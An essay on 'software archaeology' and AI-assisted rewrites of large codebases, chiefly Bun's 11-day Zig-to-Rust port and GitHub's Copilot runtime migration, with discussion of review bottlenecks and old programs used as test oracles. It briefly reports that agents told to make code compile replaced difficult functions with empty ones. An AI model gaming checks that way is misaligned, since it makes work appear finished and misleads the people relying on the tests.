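Even a well-kept list of open problems needs revising. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection from several fields of mathematics, had to drop one problem after a review found the answer in the literature, and move four others because mathematicians or AI systems solved them during 2026. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects 50 conjectures that papers written with AI report as settled, 14 of them connected with Erdős. It does not treat 50 as a definitive count, partly because some of the results may overlap with earlier work.

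A list also contains only questions that someone has asked. Nobody had listed "find a use for fish oil in Raynaud's disease" as an open problem before Swanson suggested it. For inventions in general, there is no list to search and no agreed rule for when two ideas count as one invention. People can count the missed inventions they later find, but that number depends on how hard they look. Finds on the Erdős list jumped in 2025 because language models had become good at searching, so the jump is almost no evidence of whether the number of overlooked results was growing. Edelson's law may well be true, but it is almost useless as a symptom to watch for.

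### Programming as archaeology

Vinge's forecast that programming would consist of "software archeology" or reinventing the wheel also depends on people failing to keep up with the code they have written. In the 2007 talk he imagined people finally redoing a century of "really crummy software" cleanly, but added "Yeah, right" to show that he doubted it would happen.

Vernor Vinge's 1999 novel *A Deepness in the Sky* shows how he thought this would work. Its interstellar traders run their ships on software that has accumulated for thousands of years. Their clocks seem to count seconds from the first Moon landing, but the count actually starts a few months later, at the zero second of one of the first computer operating systems. Unix systems count from the start of 1970, so the joke is that some routine from today is still running beneath all the later software.

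One character, Pham Nuwen, trains as a programmer-archaeologist. His teachers call their situation a mature programming environment. Hardware reached its limit long ago, programmers have had centuries to write code, and there is "far more significant code than can be rationalized". A programmer can at most understand the general layers and know how to find an odd tool when it's needed. When Pham suggests rewriting everything, his companions answer that he and a thousand friends would need a century. By then the new system would have its own inconsistencies and still wouldn't work with every old application.

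The plateau makes this worse because no new kind of machine makes old programs obsolete and no faster machine makes a fresh start attractive. But the characters' two objections to rewriting, the labour and the new inconsistencies, apply equally while hardware is improving. Companies in the 2000s kept old code for both reasons. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls a famous essay from 2000 in which the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make.

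Rewrites by hand have a third problem, which is that the old program keeps changing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical case. A team expects to need nine months, but when they are over, there are about six months of work left because colleagues have added features to the old program. On those figures, each month of rewriting creates two-thirds of a month of extra work, and the whole job takes

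9 / (1 − 2/3) = 27 months

unless the company stops adding features. If the team could rewrite 33 times as fast, each month of rewriting would create only about 2% extra work and the problem would almost disappear.

### How Bun moved to Rust in 11 days

In 2026 AI provided roughly that speed. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a browser. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and its users ran into crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to move it to Rust. Sumner had ruled that out until a new AI model, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable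 5, made a rewrite worth trying.

The work took 11 days in May and went through five stages.

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in Zig into Rust. Agents, all of them copies of Claude, then worked out when each piece of data should be released.
2. The agents tried the method on three files.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files, writing as many as 1,300 lines a minute. None of the result worked yet.
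4. They fixed about 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed failures until every test passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports.

At least two other agents reviewed the code each agent wrote. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner watched for repeated mistakes and changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point, for example, agents told to make the code compile were replacing difficult functions with empty ones.

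The main check was the test suite. Because the Bun team had written it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, the suite could test the new program exactly as it had tested the old one. On Linux it made almost 1.4 million individual checks, and Sumner says the agents didn't skip or delete any tests.

The AI would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents for each line of Zig. Three engineers at $100 an hour cost about $600,000 a year, so the rewrite saved proportionally less money than time. The FAA's rewritten console code cost about $1,600 a line, but much of that went to deciding what the consoles should do. Bun's rewrite didn't need that work because the old code already defined what the new code should do.

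Soon after the merge, heise online's *AI Porting* reported that users were finding problems the Zig version didn't have. By July Sumner knew of 19 such problems, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a safety check contained a step that added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a step, but Rust removes this kind of check from finished releases, so the step was lost. In another, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

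The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, uses much less memory in some long-running jobs and is 2% to 5% faster. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, so he has an interest in the project's success. He wrote that Anthropic's own programming tool had been running on the new Bun since June, and Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the unreleased version's number in his own copy of the tool.

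At this rate, the job Pham's companions described, a thousand people working for a century, would cost about $5.5 billion. A thousand such projects running in parallel would finish it in a year. A large company could afford the labour. The companions also warned of new inconsistencies, and the 19 defects are a small example of these.

### GitHub's replacement of its Copilot software

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took a more gradual approach with the software that runs its Copilot programming agent. A summary of *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as impractical before agents. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the work, and his teammates reviewed it and built the connections to other programs.

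| | Bun | Copilot agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,000 lines of Zig | over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| Method | everything at once | one component at a time |
| Price of the AI | $165,000 | $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | three engineers for a year | a team for one to two years |

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 separate changes, which automated tests and human reviewers checked. An interface let the new Rust components work inside the old program, so the team did not have to switch everything over at once. It published 135 releases during the rewrite, according to Engineer's Codex. A faulty component could therefore reach users while most of the program was still old code, which limits the damage and makes the fault easier to trace. It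 also means that users did some of the testing, and that a tally of defects like Sumner's is harder to make because faults from the rewrite are mixed with those from ordinary changes.

In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new software ran 3 to 6 times as fast as the old when run as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast when built directly into another program, an option users have to switch on. GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense because of the work teammates did. The $120,000 also doesn't include about three weeks of Toub's own time or any of his reviewers' time.

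Both rewrites would take a person far longer than 27 hours, AI's measured time horizon. They were possible because the work splits into thousands of small pieces, each with a quick automatic check. An agent that makes a mistake in one file gets a compiler error or a failed test, and corrects the mistake before other work depends on it.

### More code than people can read

Jovanović also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 4,000 hours, or two working years, to read it once. Sumner would have needed 390 such reviewers to keep up with Bun's agents at their fastest. He read much of the code himself, alongside the Zig original, but relied mainly on the tests and other agents.

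Code that nobody on the team has read is inherited code from its first day. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) mentions programmers who already see it this way. Sumner avoided much of this problem by keeping Bun's translation from Zig to Rust so literal that anyone who knew the old version could follow the new one. As a result, Bun kept its old structure and at least one old mistake, an off-by-one error that the agents copied. The translation was fast and successful, but it wasn't the clean redesign that the programmers in Vinge's scenario dream of.

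Other companies have run into the same limit on attention. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) discusses how changes proposed by Spotify's AI agent pile up and cause bottlenecks. Even Anthropic, which sells such agents, says in *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* that they can finish the programming in months but that "change management still sets the pace".

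The same can happen with security flaws if AI finds them faster than people can fix them. Many maintainers of widely used programs are volunteers, and they have to understand each report before acting on it. Bun's team has had few reports to handle so far. According to Sumner, an automatic tester has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times since the rewrite, and Claude has drafted about 15 fixes for people to review. A long list of unfixed flaws wouldn't prove that maintainers were failing to cope. If reports doubled every month and every fix took three months, only an eighth of the flaws reported so far would be fixed at any moment, even though maintainers eventually fixed them all.

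Such a backlog would look like Edelson's law applied to repairs, since the number of known improvements that nobody had made would be growing. Faster discovery would cause it, so it would not be a sign of a plateau. If AI stopped improving, maintainers would have a better chance of catching up.

AI can also reduce the amount of old code. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) describes how Uber's agents deleted code controlled by more than 16,000 outdated switches, which programmers had added to turn features on and off. The teams that owned the code reviewed each change. But cheap programming also removes a reason to keep code small. Engineer's Codex reports that Shopify is replacing its shared phone apps with separate versions for iPhone and Android because maintaining two has become affordable. Discord is instead sharing more code between its desktop and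 phone programs. The total amount of inherited code could therefore rise or fall.

### The old program as an answer key

A rewrite is easier than a new system mainly because the old program's output can serve as the correct answer. Programmers can run both versions on as many inputs as they like and compare the results. Willison quotes a developer who used AI to move about 25,000 lines of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in two weeks. The developer required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and reported no new faults.

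If two programs agree on n randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about 3/n of all inputs of that kind. After a million matching results, that limit is about three in a million. For a new program with no existing program to compare it with, a person has to work out the correct result of each test. A million tests at one minute each would take more than eight working years.

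The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the sample. Bun passed well over a million checks and still had 19 new defects, because people used it in ways the tests didn't cover. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a further safeguard, a tool that plants deliberate errors in the new program and checks whether the tests catch them. If the tests miss 10 of 100 planted errors, they have probably missed some real ones too.

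Old programs are also imperfect answer keys because their code doesn't capture everything the system does. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* calls the existing code "the most faithful spec of the product", because users depend on what it does, whatever the documents say. But Osmani warns that some of an old system's behaviour comes from other services, temporary repairs and habits that colleagues have built around it. Agents that read only the code will miss these.

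van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, makes this objection's practical side vivid. Microsoft had advertised a job with the goal of replacing its C and C++ code, about a billion lines, by 2030, at a rate of one engineer, one month and a million lines. Van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise systems of several million lines in months, and worries about directors in government and finance who would love to believe it. Sumner's pace was in fact about 1.5 million lines a month. But he had written the original program himself and had an excellent set of tests, and a bank with a forty-year-old payment system may have neither.

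A new system with a vague specification is harder still. Customers of Vinge's mongo projects can't describe what they want, and comparing versions can't settle what the program should do. Brooks called deciding this the essential part of the work. The FAA's planned replacement for STARS and ERAM falls in between. Engineers could check much of its aircraft tracking against the two old systems, but no existing program shows how a single system should serve both kinds of facility.
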